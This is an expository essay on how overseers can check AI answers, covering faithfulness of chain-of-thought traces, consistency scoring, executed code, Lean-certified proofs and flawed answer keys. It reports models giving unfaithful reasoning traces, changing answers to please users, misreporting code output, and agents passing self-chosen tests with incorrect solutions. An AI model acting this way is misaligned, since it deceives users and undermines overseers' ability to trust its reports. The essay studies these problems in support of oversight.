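Korbak and colleagues (2025) describe readable reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity. They call it fragile partly because developers could build models that do more of their reasoning in activations and less in words. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that this could widen the gap between a model's reasoning and its text.

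### Where the positions conflict

Some of these positions are compatible because they concern different uses of a trace. If a model copies 408 from a note and then writes a correct multiplication, Barez and colleagues would reject the multiplication as an explanation, since it didn't produce the answer. A reader who checks it still learns that 408 is right. The advice from Arcuschin and colleagues matters most to someone who can't check every line and has to decide how much more to trust an answer when its trace seems coherent.

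Korbak and colleagues and METR are mainly interested in whether traces help people monitor what models do. An incomplete trace can still help with that, because one revealing sentence may be enough to raise a concern. A trace in which nothing looks wrong is much less useful to an overseer who wants to know whether an answer is right.

The clearest disagreement is about how much trust to start with. While nostalgebraist advises readers to "assume good faith and see where it gets you", Barez and colleagues want a trace verified before anyone relies on it as an explanation. The worked example doesn't support either as a general policy, because the value of a coherent trace depends so much on the task. But an increase from 90% to 92% would not justify skipping other checks on a decision with serious consequences.

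They also disagree about what that verification could be. Barez and colleagues suggest altering activations and training other models to recognize which steps affected the answer. They acknowledge that current tools for examining activations can take a lot of computing power, may not work well on larger models, and are hard even for experts to interpret. They also note that when researchers block one internal route, another can take over, a problem that nostalgebraist says all these methods share. Barez and colleagues treat this finding as a reason to doubt traces, while nostalgebraist treats it as a difficulty for interpretation in general.

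Experiments can settle part of the dispute over whether the content of the steps matters. The content clearly matters on some tasks, such as the algebra problems in Lanham and colleagues' corruption tests. That counts against the strongest reading of Kambhampati and colleagues' position for those tasks. It is less clear whether the content matters in letter counting, because a model can answer from a first guess instead of from a correct tally in its steps.

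### Comparing related answers

Comparing a model's answers to related questions can reveal errors that don't show in a single reasoning trace. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that many failures are difficult or impossible to detect from a single response. A model that changes its answer to please each user may give each of them a coherent argument.

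One proposal is to train models with a score based on how their responses relate to each other. For a pair of opposite questions, the score could be 0 if the answers are opposite and −1 if they are the same. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest a similar penalty for the pattern they found. No one has to know the right answer to calculate such a score.

The consistency score can't establish that an answer is right. A model that says "strawberry" has two r's however a user words the question is perfectly consistent but wrong. Pres and colleagues therefore combine the score with an ordinary measure of performance.

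### Running code

A program can count letters without the difficulties a language model has. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3. Python works on the characters themselves, so the result doesn't depend on how a tokenizer would divide the word, and no first guess influences it.

The result still answers only the question written in the code. The same instruction returns 2 for "Raspberry", because Python treats the capital R as a different character, but a person who asked how many r's the word has would probably expect 3. The instruction would also return 2 if the model misspelled "strawberry" as "strawbery" in the code.

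An overseer also needs to know that the program ran, and a model's statement that it ran a loop, like GPT-4o's, is not enough. A log from the software that runs the code, showing the instruction and the output, would be better evidence. The model could still misreport the output, since GPT-4o rejected a 3 that appeared in its own text.

For harder tasks, someone has to decide what the code should test. Luo and colleagues found that only about half the solutions that passed AI agents' own tests were correct. The tests ran outside the model, but the agents had chosen them.

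### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can get a much stronger check from Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct (Fortnow, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

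In the terms of the worked example, the share of invalid proofs that Lean accepts is close to zero. An accepted proof therefore makes the formal theorem nearly certain, even if few people expected it to be true. The lack of a Lean proof is little evidence against a result, because many correct results don't have one.

The November 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how experts use this evidence. The conjecture concerns polynomials that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a number between 0 and 1. A polynomial's degree *d* is the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term, and its variance *v* measures how much the result varies from string to string. A bit's influence is how much the result changes on average when that bit flips. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*,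 however long the string is.

The conjecture matters for quantum computing because an earlier theorem shows that if a quantum computer reads its input *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading one influential bit after another until the polynomial hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, this takes few enough reads that a quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

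The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system that used a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and that Lean accepted it. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and sent PSI comments.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) reported not yet understanding the proof, but believing it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. Neither reason depends on whether the model's explanation sounded convincing. Aaronson also recalled blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof of the same conjecture that turned out to be fallacious.

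A certificate can establish a result even when people can't follow the argument. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. Moshkovitz compared the text to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", but it had a Lean certificate.

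Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge obtained a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic models in November, and that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. No one could check a proof that long by reading it.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean checks the theorem as someone has written it in code, which may differ from the theorem they intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

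One commenter on Fortnow's post warned that people who don't know Lean can't know what they have formalized. Another thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, since such bugs seemed to appear only in examples designed to exploit them. Fortnow notes that people can now have AI write the Lean code, which makes this concern more important because the same model might write both the statement and the proof.

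The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture provides a harmless example of how statements can differ. PSI's article first defines a bit's influence as the average change in the polynomial when the bit flips, then, in an illustration, as the average of the squared change. The illustration uses this polynomial on four bits:

*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.5 by the first definition and 0.25 by the second. The conjecture is true under both definitions or under neither. No change can exceed 1, so the average squared change is at most the average change and at least the square of the average change. If one of these averages is always at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, then so is the other, though the power may differ. With another theorem, a small difference in a definition could matter a great deal, and Lean would not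 warn about it.

An overseer still has to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. If one formal statement in a hundred differs from what its author meant, roughly one certificate in a hundred will be for the wrong theorem, however reliably Lean checks proofs. The share could be higher, because a misstated theorem may be easier to prove.

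People can also misunderstand what a correct theorem implies. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson pointed out that the proof rules out only one type of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. The proof doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Shor's method for factoring large numbers.

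### When the answer key is wrong

Most questions have no Lean proof, and the outside check is often an expert's earlier answer, which may be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, each with an expert's worked solution. They converted the answers to numbers that would be hard to guess, so that a program could compare them with a model's answers.

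OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and computing tools, solved 49 of the 50. Its score first seemed lower because several more of its answers didn't match the key. The researchers looked more closely, consulted the experts, and found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

A model that disagrees with the answer key isn't always wrong, especially if the model is very accurate. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time and the key 94% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the model is right about three times out of four.

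These cases show that it helps to have someone check the working after a disagreement, but they aren't clear evidence that the model's own trace helps. The program scored only final answers, and Chandra and colleagues don't report whether Astra's written work helped the experts find their errors. The experts could have rechecked their calculations simply because the numbers didn't match.

The comparison also depended on what the questions meant. An analysis after the final runs found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues adjusted the key to allow for the models' different choices. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 used initial values from a published paper although the question gave different ones. A reader who checked only for contradictions within the calculation could miss that error, but comparing the values with the question would reveal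 it.

An answer key can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the model. The answers to these problems were numbers that were hard to guess, so two unrelated errors would rarely produce the same one. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes a shared error more likely.
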